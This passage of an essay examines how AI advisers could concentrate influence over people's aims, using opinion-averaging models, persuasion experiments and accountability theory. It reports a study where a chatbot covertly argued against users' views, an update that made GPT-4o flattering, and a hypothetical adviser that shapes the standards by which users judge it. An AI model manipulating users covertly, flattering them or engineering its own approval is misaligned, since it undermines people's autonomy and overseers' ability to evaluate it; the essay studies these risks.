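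OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz says the October revision left such red lines unchanged. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also argues against concentrating control of AI in a few hands and says more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it. OpenAI still writes the Spec, however. Mowshowitz notes that the same revision removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which the company classed as style guidance. He thinks they were values, but he could only object after they had been removed.

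The Model Spec and Claude's constitution are better evidence of what the companies intend than of what their models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Askell and colleagues likewise say that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and promise to report the differences. If the documents are sincere, neither company is trying to choose its users' aims. But they reveal much less about the leanings that training produces by accident. OpenAI's red line covers people who use a model to manipulate others, but not a leaning that all the copies share and nobody is using for anything.

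## How concentrated influence becomes when one AI system advises most people

A leaning shared by all copies of a model might barely affect a country or might change it a great deal, depending on how much people rely on the model and whether the friends, teachers and newspapers they listen to rely on it too. Concentration of influence is the degree to which a population's views or aims depend on one source. Economists can measure it by looking at how people divide their attention, or by working out whose opinions eventually change everyone else's.

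### Shares of attention

The economist Andrea Prat developed the attention measure for news. Prat's *Media Power* (2018) defines a news organization's power as its ability to get voters to make choices they wouldn't make if reporting were unbiased. To estimate this power, Kennedy and Prat (2019) begin with a survey table that has a row for each person, a column for each source, and a 1 wherever the person follows the source. If someone follows four sources and divides her attention equally, each gets a quarter of it. A source's attention share is the average of these fractions over the population, including people who ignore it.

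The same method works for advice. Suppose four women in a village consult these sources about what to do with their lives:

| | Sources she consults | AI adviser's fraction | Teacher's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Adviser | 1 | 0 |
| Beth | Adviser, teacher | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clara | Adviser, teacher, priest, local paper | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dora | Teacher, local paper | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attention share | | 0.44 | 0.31 |

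The adviser and the teacher each reach three of the four women, but the adviser has the larger share of influence because Anna consults nothing else. So the number of people who use chatbots is a poor guide to concentration. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) puts the number who talk to general-purpose chatbots each week in the hundreds of millions, but some of them may ask only about spreadsheets. To measure influence on people's aims, we would need to know whom else they consult before they leave a job or a marriage.

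We would also need to decide what counts as one source. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can we measure media power?* (2014), Prat's index adds together everything a company owns, so in 2012 it treated Fox and the *Wall Street Journal* as parts of News Corp. An index for AI advisers would have to add together all the apps that run on one company's model.

Prat's index is an upper bound that holds under a wide range of assumptions about voters. A simple case shows why the share of attention matters. Suppose people weigh what they hear by how much attention they give it. One owner has a share *a* of everyone's attention and backs a single candidate in all its coverage. The other sources report honestly, and their evidence favours the opponent by a margin *m*, from 0 (evenly balanced) to 1 (completely one-sided). The owner outweighs them if *a* is greater than (1 − *a*)*m*, or equivalently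 if *m* is less than *a*/(1 − *a*). An owner with a fifth of the attention can therefore overcome any margin below 0.25, and one with just over half can outweigh all the other sources even when their evidence is completely one-sided.

### Whose opinions move the rest

Attention shares leave out indirect influence. If the teacher prepares her lessons with the AI adviser's help, its views reach Dora too, although her row shows a zero. The statistician Morris DeGroot's model of opinion averaging, which Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, restates, takes account of this. Each person *i* gives a weight *T*ᵢⱼ to the latest opinion of each person *j*, and her weights add up to 1. In every round, she replaces her opinion with the weighted average of the opinions she listens to:

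*p*ᵢ(*t*) = Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ(*t* − 1)

If everyone can influence everyone else, at least through other people, and opinions don't simply go round in a cycle, they all converge on one number. That number is a weighted average of the opinions people started with, and the weight on person *j*'s starting opinion is her influence, *s*ⱼ. Influences add up to 1 and satisfy

*s*ⱼ = Σᵢ *T*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ

so a person is influential if influential people listen to her.

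*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) uses this model to study when a large society learns the truth. Everyone starts with an independent guess that is right on average but contains some error. Golub and Jackson proved that as the society grows, all opinions converge to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. If one person keeps a fixed share of the influence, that person's error doesn't average out, however large the society becomes.

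Suppose 1,000 people are guessing next year's price of milk, and each first guess is typically 10 pence out. If they stand in a circle and each repeatedly averages her guess with those of her two neighbours, they eventually agree on a price that is typically 0.3 pence out, and everyone has an influence of 1/1,000 on it. Now suppose one of them is a counsellor. Everyone else gives equal weight to her own guess and the counsellor's, while the counsellor gives equal weight to all 1,000 guesses. The counsellor's influence is then about a third, and the agreed price is typically 3.3 pence out. With a million people, the circle's error would fall to about 0.01 pence, but the counsellor's group would still typically be 3.3 pence out.

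This counsellor listens to everybody equally, but that isn't enough to solve the problem, because her first guess reaches everyone before she has heard any of theirs. Her group also agrees much sooner than the circle does, but Jackson and Golub (2020), in a shorter paper with the same title, note that the speed of agreement does not in general indicate its accuracy. They also show that a small group can do the same damage as one person if everyone gives the group at least some minimum weight, directly or through other people. Five AI companies whose models everyone consulted would be such a group. Their errors might partly cancel, but adding more people to the society would not remove the remaining error.

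The theorem assumes that the adviser starts out about as fallible as everyone else. An AI model trained on the writing of millions of people may start with a much better estimate of the price of milk than any villager has, in which case the villagers would do well to trust it. People also keep learning after their first guess. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) cites a model by Jadbabaie and colleagues in which a constant supply of new information overcomes the influence of any individual, as long as the society's members have basic connections to each other. A farmer gets such information about milk prices every week. Because she lives only one life, she gets much less about whether farming is a good way to spend it.

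More importantly, an aim isn't an estimate of something with a known right answer, so the theorem can't show that concentrated influence gives people worse aims. But it does show that a large population doesn't protect people from one adviser's peculiarities if everyone keeps listening to that adviser.

### An adviser that never changes its mind

Villagers change one another's minds, but between updates an AI model gives much the same answers however many users disagree with it. To see what difference this makes, let a number from 0 to 100 represent how strongly someone wants to stay on the land. The village average is 40, and the adviser's answers amount to 80. In each round, everyone gives weight 0.1 to the adviser and 0.9 to the village average, *x*:

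*x*(*t* + 1) = 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × *x*(*t*)

The gap between the village and the adviser shrinks by a tenth each round. After 22 rounds, about 10 percent of the original gap is left (0.9²² ≈ 0.10) and the village average has reached 76, and it eventually reaches 80. The adviser never had more than a tenth of anyone's attention, but it ends up with all the influence because it is the only participant whose position never changes.

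The villagers would come to agree with one another even without the adviser, because they all listen to the same village average and so hold identical opinions after one round. Without the adviser, their shared opinion would have stayed at 40, so the adviser determines only where that opinion ends up.

Real people rarely forget their original views completely. Suppose each villager gives a weight of 0.3 to her original view, 0.1 to the adviser and 0.6 to the village average. The average then settles where *x* = 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.6*x*. This gives *x* = 50, only a quarter of the way from 40 to 80. In general, the average moves a fraction *w*/(*w* + *k*) of the way from its original value to the adviser's view, where *w* is the weight on the adviser and *k* is the weight on people's original views. The weight on other villagers affects how alike people become, but not where the average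 settles.

The table compares different weights, using two women who start at 20 and 60.

| Weight on adviser | Weight on original view | Weight on village average | Village average ends at | Final gap between the women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 40 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 60 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 80 | 0 |

In the top row, the gap between the women falls from 40 points to 12 without an adviser, so an ordinary village can make its members more alike without a designer or a machine. Adding the adviser in the next row moves both women 10 points towards staying on the land and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Concentration and homogenization, meaning a fall in the differences between people, can therefore each occur without the other. A study that measures only whether people become more alike could miss an adviser's influence on all of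 them.

The weight a person puts on her original view can also represent any other influence that the adviser doesn't change, such as her own experience of milking or a grandmother who has never used a chatbot. If the grandmother starts consulting the adviser, she becomes part of the village average instead, and no longer keeps anyone from moving toward the adviser's view. A rival source therefore reduces concentration only to the extent that its views don't come from the adviser.

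### Adding a second adviser

Suppose the village also has a second fixed adviser, whose answers amount to 20. Everyone gives weight 0.05 to each adviser and 0.9 to the village average, and nobody holds on to their original view. The villagers all end up at 50, halfway between the two advisers. If they instead give the first adviser 0.07 and the second 0.03, they all end up at 62. In both cases the villagers end up with the same aim, even though their two advisers strongly disagree.

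Differences last only if people weight the advisers differently. Suppose half the village gives its 0.1 weight to one adviser and the other half gives it to the second, while everybody still gives 0.9 to the village average. The two halves settle at 53 and 47. If each half also stops listening to the other and averages only among its own members, they settle at 80 and 20. The village then keeps both views, but each woman hears only one, as the dissenter's daughter does among Mill's competing schools.

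A second adviser limits what either company can do alone. If one of two equally weighted advisers shifts its answers by 20 points, the village's compromise moves by 10. A sole adviser would eventually move the village by the full 20. This difference matters a good deal to anyone worried that someone might deliberately use an adviser to influence the village.

### Three models that moved people the same way

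The averaging model shows what could happen, but its weights are invented. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether talking to an AI model changes which values people put first. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that people had posted online:

- whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the present one
- whether to accept a sports scholarship or study law as one's stepfather wants
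- whether to move out when one's family depends on one's rent and one's care of a younger sibling

For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then rated how much they resembled people who held various values. They did the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, the researchers assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which acted as "thinking partners" for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 people read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations and couldn't reply to it.

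The main measure was how much weight people put on personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social values, such as tradition and concern for others. The ratings ran from 1 to 6. Compared with the people who only read the summary, those who talked to a model shifted towards personal values by:

| | Shift towards personal values | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
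| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

These effects are small to medium, and most of the change came from people giving more importance to achievement and power. By the next task, the differences from the comparison group had fallen to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. How much people liked the model did not significantly predict how much they changed.

The advice people wrote did not become detectably more alike. Writers borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations with the model, but the dilemma they were writing about affected their advice far more than whether they had used a model. People's value rankings did not detectably converge either. By the third task, however, people who had talked to a model differed less from one another than people in the comparison group did in how strongly they favoured some values over others, partly because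 differences had grown within the comparison group.

So the result looks more like the second row of the earlier table, where everyone moves in one direction and the differences survive, than like people becoming the same. It also suggests that a country could move in a shared direction even if its people were divided among the three companies. But the shift lasted less than one session, and the study can't show whether it would build up over years of use.

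It also does not show that the shift came from the models' own values. People in the conversations spent about four minutes longer on the task than people who read the summary, and had to think up replies. A friend who asked similar open questions might have made them just as concerned with personal success. Rahman and colleagues note that earlier tests find commercial models tend towards the values of rich Western societies. That fits the direction of the change, but settling the question would require a comparison with human thinking partners.

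### How similar the models are

Rahman and colleagues also compared the models' texts by cosine similarity, which scores closeness in meaning up to a maximum of 1. Replies that one model gave to different people about the same dilemma averaged between 0.88 and 0.90, while the people's own messages averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. Some of that difference must come from the study's design, since every conversation opened with the same scripted question. Still, people who brought quite varied thoughts to a model got fairly uniform replies.

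Similarity between models from different companies was lower but still high. When the three models separately summarized the considerations in each dilemma, the similarity score for their summaries was 0.84 for the job, 0.76 for moving out and 0.72 for the scholarship. The models were restating the same facts, so their summaries ought to be similar. The scores would be more worrying if the models had been suggesting what to do.

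Training may be part of the reason. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) reviews findings that models given further training after learning to predict text express a smaller range of concepts than versions without it, and do worse at open-ended creative tasks. Adding randomness to a model's word choice tends to reduce coherence more than it increases novelty.

Rios-Sialer also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, for love stories about a nurse. With no other guidance, it usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening words made the nurse male, it wrote more same-sex relationships. Sometimes, even after an opening about a nurse and "his partner", it continued the sentence in a way that made the nurse a woman. A reader who asked for one story wouldn't find a female nurse odd, because the pattern shows up only across many stories.

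The evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike is stronger than the evidence that it makes their values more alike. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which stories written with AI ideas resembled one another more than stories written without them. They also cite a 2025 paper by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, which found that AI suggestions pull writing towards Western styles. In those experiments the AI supplied some of the content. The thinking partners in Rahman's study were not allowed to recommend anything, and participants couldn't paste text into their advice, which may be why the advice stayed varied. A young woman who asks an adviser to list careers for her is more like the writers who asked for story ideas than like Rahman's participants.

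### How much weight people give to AI

In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy before and after discussing it by text with a person or a model. The debaters moved ratings by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did. The models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the model by 21 pence.

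The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can say. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost at once. A model held to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion also depended more on how many checkable claims a conversation contained than on how many were accurate, and people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. People who trust an adviser based on how much it seems to know may therefore trust it more simply because it says more.

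These effects had mostly faded among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the averaging model, this means people drifted most of the way back to where they had started. An adviser that people consult every week could renew its effect before it faded, but the study did not test repeated contact.

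Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to testing ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots for eight weeks. One secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two were unmodified, but users of one also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

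This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot could quietly change a population's opinion on a policy that seldom comes up. It is less reassuring about whether a chatbot could change people's aims. People probably don't often mention economic policy when asking for help with an email, so the hidden arguments had few chances to work. But someone deciding whether to leave a farm raises the subject herself and may return to it for months. Her conversations would deal with the question about as directly as the open conversation did, even if the adviser was not trying to persuade her.

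People may also give an AI adviser more weight because they think it can't change its mind. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The same kind of model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many people saw an AI's position as fixed, or thought it had no real opinion, so they saw little point in arguing. In the averaging model, the fixed adviser prevails because other people's opinions don't affect it, while in these studies the mere assumption that the AI wouldn't change its position seems to have made people argue less.

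Such experiments may still overstate how much AI persuades people in everyday life. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion in studies has not turned into persuasion in the real world, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve. Most people won't spend 15 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger or an AI unless they are paid. This is a strong objection to fears about election campaigns, but a weaker one to fears about AI advisers, because their users start the conversation and want an answer.

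The averaging model may also underestimate the effect of a small push that reaches everyone at once, because it leaves out the thresholds at which social norms change. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) reviews evidence that a quarter of a population or less can tip a norm if their preferences are coordinated, though researchers still debate the threshold. Suppose young people in a village start leaving freely once 25 percent of them want to, because leaving no longer looks like betrayal. A shared leaning that raised the figure from 23 to 26 percent would change the whole village, while the same three-point rise from 10 percent would change hardly anything.

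### Whether personalization keeps people different

In the averaging model, an AI adviser that tailors its answers to each user leaves people's views further apart than one that gives everyone the same answer, but it shifts the average view just as much if its answers have the same average. In the earlier example, two women start at 20 and 60, with weights of 0.1 on the adviser, 0.3 on their original views and 0.6 on the village. If the adviser still averages 80 but adjusts its answer to each villager's starting point, giving the woman at 20 an answer of 60 and the woman at 60 an answer of 100, they finish at 42 and 58. The gap between them is 16, compared with 12 when everyone gets the same answer, but the village average is 50 in both cases.

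Personalization can therefore preserve differences without making influence less concentrated. It may also make it harder to notice that the replies lean the same way. Two neighbours could compare phones and discover that everyone in the village had received the same sentence in praise of farming. But if one gets a reply about her cows and the other about her father's health, they may not realize that both replies encourage them to stay.

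An AI adviser can also widen differences. If it only repeated each woman's original view back to her, the village average would be 40 and the two women would be 16 points apart, further than they would have been without it. Whether this is good for them depends on what the adviser preserves. A woman who keeps an unusual ambition because the adviser takes it seriously benefits. But if the adviser spends a year repeating a woman's passing remark about farming, she may just have had less chance to change her mind.

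Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring a political message to the individual, or letting them discuss it with the AI, was not much more persuasive than a single generic message. This suggests that a company would gain little by writing a separate argument for each person, and that an AI with the same leaning in every conversation could have most of the effect of one that tailors its arguments.

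In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI to strengthen some participants' political views and weaken those of others. The conversations made people less confident in their views, for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make anyone more confident. If the same is true of people's aims, advisers that flatter people would do less to harden their opinions and drive them apart than one might fear. But someone less sure of her original view may also give it less weight in future, and in the averaging model that moves her closer both to the adviser and to everyone else.

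Personalized advice probably keeps people more different than one standard answer would, especially in the details of what they do. One woman might become a nurse and another an engineer, each on advice that suited her well. If the same adviser also taught both to put career before family, their aims would change in the same way, and their different jobs would make the change hard to notice.

### Whether more providers would restore plurality

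More companies would help most if their models leaned in different directions. In the village with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, a single adviser at 80 moves the average from 40 to 50. If half its weight goes to a second adviser at 20, the average ends at 42.5. If the second adviser is at 76, the average ends at 49.5, almost the same as with one adviser. This second adviser is like the second prosecutor, who has no reason to change what the judge hears. The three models in Rahman's experiment moved people in nearly the same direction, so the real situation may be closer to the case with the second adviser at 76, at least for the values in that experiment.

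Models also differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 responses or participants in total. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Two providers with the same number of users may therefore have unequal influence, and a compromise between them would lie closer to the more persuasive one. A regulator who counted only companies or users would miss this difference in influence.

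Rivals can also make people more careful. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their political party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent, and people who saw the warning pushed back more. A competing company would have a strong reason to publicize such a bias. But the participants were resisting correction of a mistake, so a rival's warning can make people resist true answers as well as slanted ones. Companies also have no incentive to warn people about a bias that their own models share.

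Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that even if every campaign and charity could use the best models, the companies that supply those models could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions a model will argue for. Having several suppliers makes this harder for any one of them, but it helps little if they all refuse to argue for the same positions, whether by agreement or to avoid the same bad publicity.

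Competition policy could use Prat's measure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* proposes reviewing media mergers by their effect on attention shares across all platforms. Applied to AI advisers, such a review might stop one company from gaining more than half of everyone's attention. This would be worth doing because it would limit how far one company's plan or mistake could move a whole population. The review would not detect five companies whose models lean the same way, so a regulator would also have to compare the models' advice.

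Sources that don't take their views from AI would do more to counter a shared leaning. If the villagers doubled the weight on their original views and experience from 0.3 to 0.6, and listened to one another correspondingly less, the adviser at 80 would move the average only to 45.7. Adding a second adviser at 76 would reduce the shift much less. A young woman thinking of leaving the farm would probably learn more from a week with a working nurse than from asking another company's model, provided the nurse's advice doesn't come from the same model.

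## Whether deliberate influence is easier to hold to account than drift

The best argument for preferring a designer to drift, meaning change in a culture's aims that nobody directs, is that a designer is easier to hold to account. A regulator who found that every company's model leaned the same way would know which companies to contact. A company that shapes people's aims has staff who can explain their decisions and a model it can retrain. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI withdrew it within days. Americans who objected to the sexual repression that Skinner described, by contrast, had to win over families, churches, schools and lawmakers separately. Someone could therefore accept that designers dominate people and concentrate influence, and still prefer them to drift.

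### Four steps

Holding an influence to account takes four steps:

1. Identify the agent whose decisions produce the influence.
2. Obtain that agent's reasons.
3. Judge the reasons by some standard.
4. Impose a change if the reasons aren't good enough, by correcting, restricting or replacing the agent.

Other people can take these steps on a person's behalf, whereas she has to answer back herself. A newspaper or a court could expose Rousseau's tutor even though the boy doesn't know there is anything to dispute.

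The girl who stays home from the harvest festival cannot hold anyone to account for deciding that everyone must dance, because she cannot find anyone who decided it. If she asks her neighbours, each will say that it is the custom. They may give her reasons for following it, but nobody adopted it for those reasons. If her AI adviser keeps recommending that she stay on the farm, however, somebody can ask the company why, and a court may be able to make it answer.

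This contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because people can sometimes skip straight to the last step. A parliament can outlaw marriage at fifteen without finding out who began the custom. But laws work best against acts that officials can see, so this one would stop the weddings but not the neighbours' pity for girls still single at twenty.

### Many hands

Cultures are hard to hold to account partly because so many people contribute to them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) discusses it in large organizations, where an oil spill or a bank failure may result from hundreds of people's decisions. Blaming individuals can mean punishing people who could not have prevented the disaster, while blaming only the organization treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each did.

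Thompson starts from two ordinary tests of responsibility. A person must have helped cause the outcome, usually meaning that it would not have happened without her, and she must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

Villagers who steer a girl into farming do badly on both tests. In the five-stage example, the girl had a 0.85 chance of becoming a farmer with ten villagers steering her, and would have had a 0.81 chance with nine. Each villager can therefore say that she would probably have become a farmer anyway. Thompson rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one person, it would excuse everyone in turn. He counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else done enough to produce the result. This criterion works for an official whom a colleague would have replaced, but less well for the villagers, because none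 of them could have kept her on the farm alone.

The villagers can also plead ignorance. An aunt who asks the girl whether she is ill may not know that nine other people have done something similar that week. Thompson doesn't excuse ignorance that is deliberate or negligent, but it is nobody's job in the village to know the combined effect of these acts. He concedes that even in organizations, the harm may be greater than all the individual faults put together.

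Braham and van Hees distinguish two problems. In a responsibility void, people's combined actions lead to an outcome, but none of them is responsible for it. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The village probably has some of each. The gossip is responsible for the girl's embarrassment and the teacher for making her feel left out, but perhaps nobody is responsible for her never going to sea.

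Thompson was writing about organizations, though, and an AI company is one. If its adviser favours farming, the cause may be a mixture of the training texts, thousands of raters' small preferences and an engineer's choice of method. Knowing the company's name only nominally completes the first step. An inquiry may then stop before the third step, as Thompson thinks the 9/11 Commission did. It interviewed hundreds of people and recommended reforms to several agencies but deliberately blamed no individual. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart".

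Thompson's remedy is to make particular people responsible for an organization's structure. They watch for patterns that could cause harm and either change them or recommend changes. If they fail, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because much of the best information comes from friends inside the organization.

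A government could appoint overseers like this for an AI company. An overseer with the same responsibility for a whole culture would need power over what parents, priests and neighbours teach, and would therefore be a designer too. The argument for designers is strongest here, because making one company accountable doesn't require creating a new institution more powerful than the company.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

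Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein gave designers a further argument in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and people will eat more of whatever she puts there. Since the layout will influence them in any case, she may as well choose one that is good for them. In *The Ethics of Nudging*, Sunstein (2015) extends the point to unplanned influence, arguing that the weather nudges people, as do "spontaneous orders and invisible hands". He concludes that it is pointless to object to nudges in general, although particular nudges may be objectionable.

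An AI adviser is in the manager's position whenever a young woman asks what to do with her life, because it has to mention either nursing or farming first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that surgeons face a similar problem. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90 percent survival rate than one described as having a 10 percent fatality rate, and a surgeon who gives both figures still has to put one first.

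The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. They distinguish freedom, meaning the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, meaning her control over her own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge barely changes her alternatives, but if it works by means other than rational persuasion, her action partly reflects the tactics of whoever designed it.

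Hausman and Welch imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing subliminal messages during television programmes. They think such messages, if they worked, might threaten liberty more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who resents the law still decides to obey it, whereas the viewer has lost some control over the decision. In a passage that Gingerich (2015) quotes, they say that attempts to undermine this control are on the face of it as threatening to liberty as open coercion.

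Hausman and Welch concede that shaping must be permissible when it is unavoidable, and that a person's choice is arguably no less her own if she would have been subject to similar weaknesses without the nudge. But they insist that calculated shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if chance would have distorted her choice just as much.

Sunstein answers in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015) that nudges leave agency fully intact because people remain free to choose otherwise, and that people always exercise their agency within some arrangement of choices. This addresses freedom in the narrow sense but not the complaint about control over deliberation, which Hausman and Welch had deliberately separated from it. But their own concession weakens the idea that a nudge makes a choice less the person's own, and comparing Sally with Natalie led to the same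 conclusion about intention. The remaining complaint is about being subject to someone's will, which resembles Pettit's complaint about domination.

Even if some influence on each person is unavoidable, it doesn't follow that everyone must be influenced in the same direction. A company could have its adviser mention nursing first to a random half of the people who ask and farming first to the rest. Each person would still get a push, but the pushes would roughly cancel out across the country. Hausman and Welch say that cooling-off periods and requirements to make an active choice counteract people's weaknesses without favouring an option. The company could do something similar by having the adviser ask the young woman what matters to her before it describes either career.

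Unavoidable influence also doesn't excuse extra influence, just as the packed subway car didn't excuse Jones's shove. An adviser has to put its answer in some order, but it doesn't have to bring up a goal the young woman mentioned in January.

Nudges may also be harder to hold to account than orders. In *Nudge and Democracy*, Farrell (2011) explains that he and his co-author Cosma Shalizi object to nudges less because they coerce people than because they provide little feedback. A driver who dislikes wearing a seat belt will say so, and a legislator may hear about it, but a person who never notices that the order of an answer affected her has nothing to report. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* sets out the related objection that inconspicuous nudges are hard for individuals and voters to control. If these objections are right, choosing an influence deliberately makes it more accountable only when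 people can find out about the choice.

### Leaving a known influence in place

Suppose a company's adviser accidentally favours farming. The company's researchers find that it raises the share of school-leavers who want to stay on the land from 40 to 43 percent, and the company decides that this isn't worth fixing. The bias was much like a village custom before that decision, since nobody had chosen it, but now the company has chosen to keep it.

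Thompson's account supports this description. People who know about a harmful structure and could change it, but don't, may be responsible for the harm that follows. The discovery doesn't make the school-leavers' aims any more or less their own than they were in February. But it makes the second step possible, because the company now has a decision to explain.

The company might have a decent explanation, because removing the leaning requires some idea of what people would want without it. To estimate that, the company could compare its users with people who have no adviser, with the clients of human counsellors, or with people who used last year's model. If counsellors push school-leavers towards university, matching them would mean adopting their bias. Once the company knows about the effect, it has to choose a comparison, like Thaler and Sunstein's manager. It has chosen the leaning only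 in the sense of tolerating it, which is different from building an adviser to keep people on the land.

If knowledge creates responsibility, a company may prefer not to look. But on Thompson's account, an executive can be at fault for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that type were likely. After the GPT-4o episode, every AI company has reason to expect that training on users' approval can produce flattery. A company that trains its model this way and never checks for flattery has little excuse for not knowing about it.

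Suppose all the villagers read a sociologist's study showing that gossip keeps girls in the village from leaving. They now know as much about their influence as the company knows about its own, but no villager can end the gossip alone. Thompson requires power as well as knowledge for responsibility. The elders may have enough power to be responsible for doing nothing, and the villagers as a group could agree to stop. So knowledge removes much of the contrast between a designer and drift, but it is still harder to act on in the case of drift.

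### When a designer escapes the steps

The steps assume that people can find the agent. The boy whom Rousseau frightened into giving up his walks could not have complained about Rousseau, because the boy thought he had learned the lesson from the street. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in which manipulation is influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Even a famous company can influence people this way, since everyone may know who runs the adviser without knowing that its advice is slanted.

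People may also find the agent responsible but be unable to do anything about it. If a country's schools, clinics and ministries all depend on one adviser, a threat to replace it isn't credible. Customs are hard to replace too, but an agent can also hire lawyers, threaten to leave the country, delete its records before an inquiry or give false reasons for what it did. Because designers are agents who respond to what others do, they are easier to hold to account in good conditions but more dangerous in bad ones.

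The most serious failure comes at the third step. Suppose the adviser has influenced both what people do and the standards by which they judge it. The company then points out that most people are delighted with their lives and with the adviser.

Imagine a village of 100 people, where 40 think a good life means staying on the land and 60 think it means leaving. Each villager will vote for an adviser if it encourages the life they believe in. Suppose ten years with any adviser leaves 80 of them believing in whatever that adviser encourages.

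| The adviser encourages | Vote before anyone uses it | Vote after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 40 for, 60 against | 80 for, 20 against |
| Leaving | 60 for, 40 against | 80 for, 20 against |

The first adviser would have lost a vote held before the villagers used it. Their later approval is sincere and may even be correct, but they would have approved the other adviser by the same margin, so they can't use the result to judge which adviser they should have had.

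Approval can still be weak evidence that an adviser is good if the adviser has limited power to produce it. Suppose the villagers initially think their adviser is equally likely to be good or bad. A good adviser would win a vote 90 percent of the time, while a bad one would win 60 percent of the time by changing people's minds. If the adviser wins, the probability that it is good rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. If it loses, the probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2. A defeat is much more informative because it happens despite the adviser's ability to influence the vote. If a bad adviser also learned to win 90 percent of the time, the villagers would learn nothing from a victory.

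This is a problem for the usual defence of nudges. Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and Sugden accuses them of switching between two interpretations of that phrase. When an influence changes people's aims, it also matters when they judge. Asking them beforehand favours the aims they already had, and a new father may rightly think he knows something he didn't know before his child was born. Asking afterwards relies on aims that the influence helped to form. Asking what they would want if they corrected their mistakes doesn't help either if Hausman (2022) is right, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, that people have no stable ranking of alternatives to recover.

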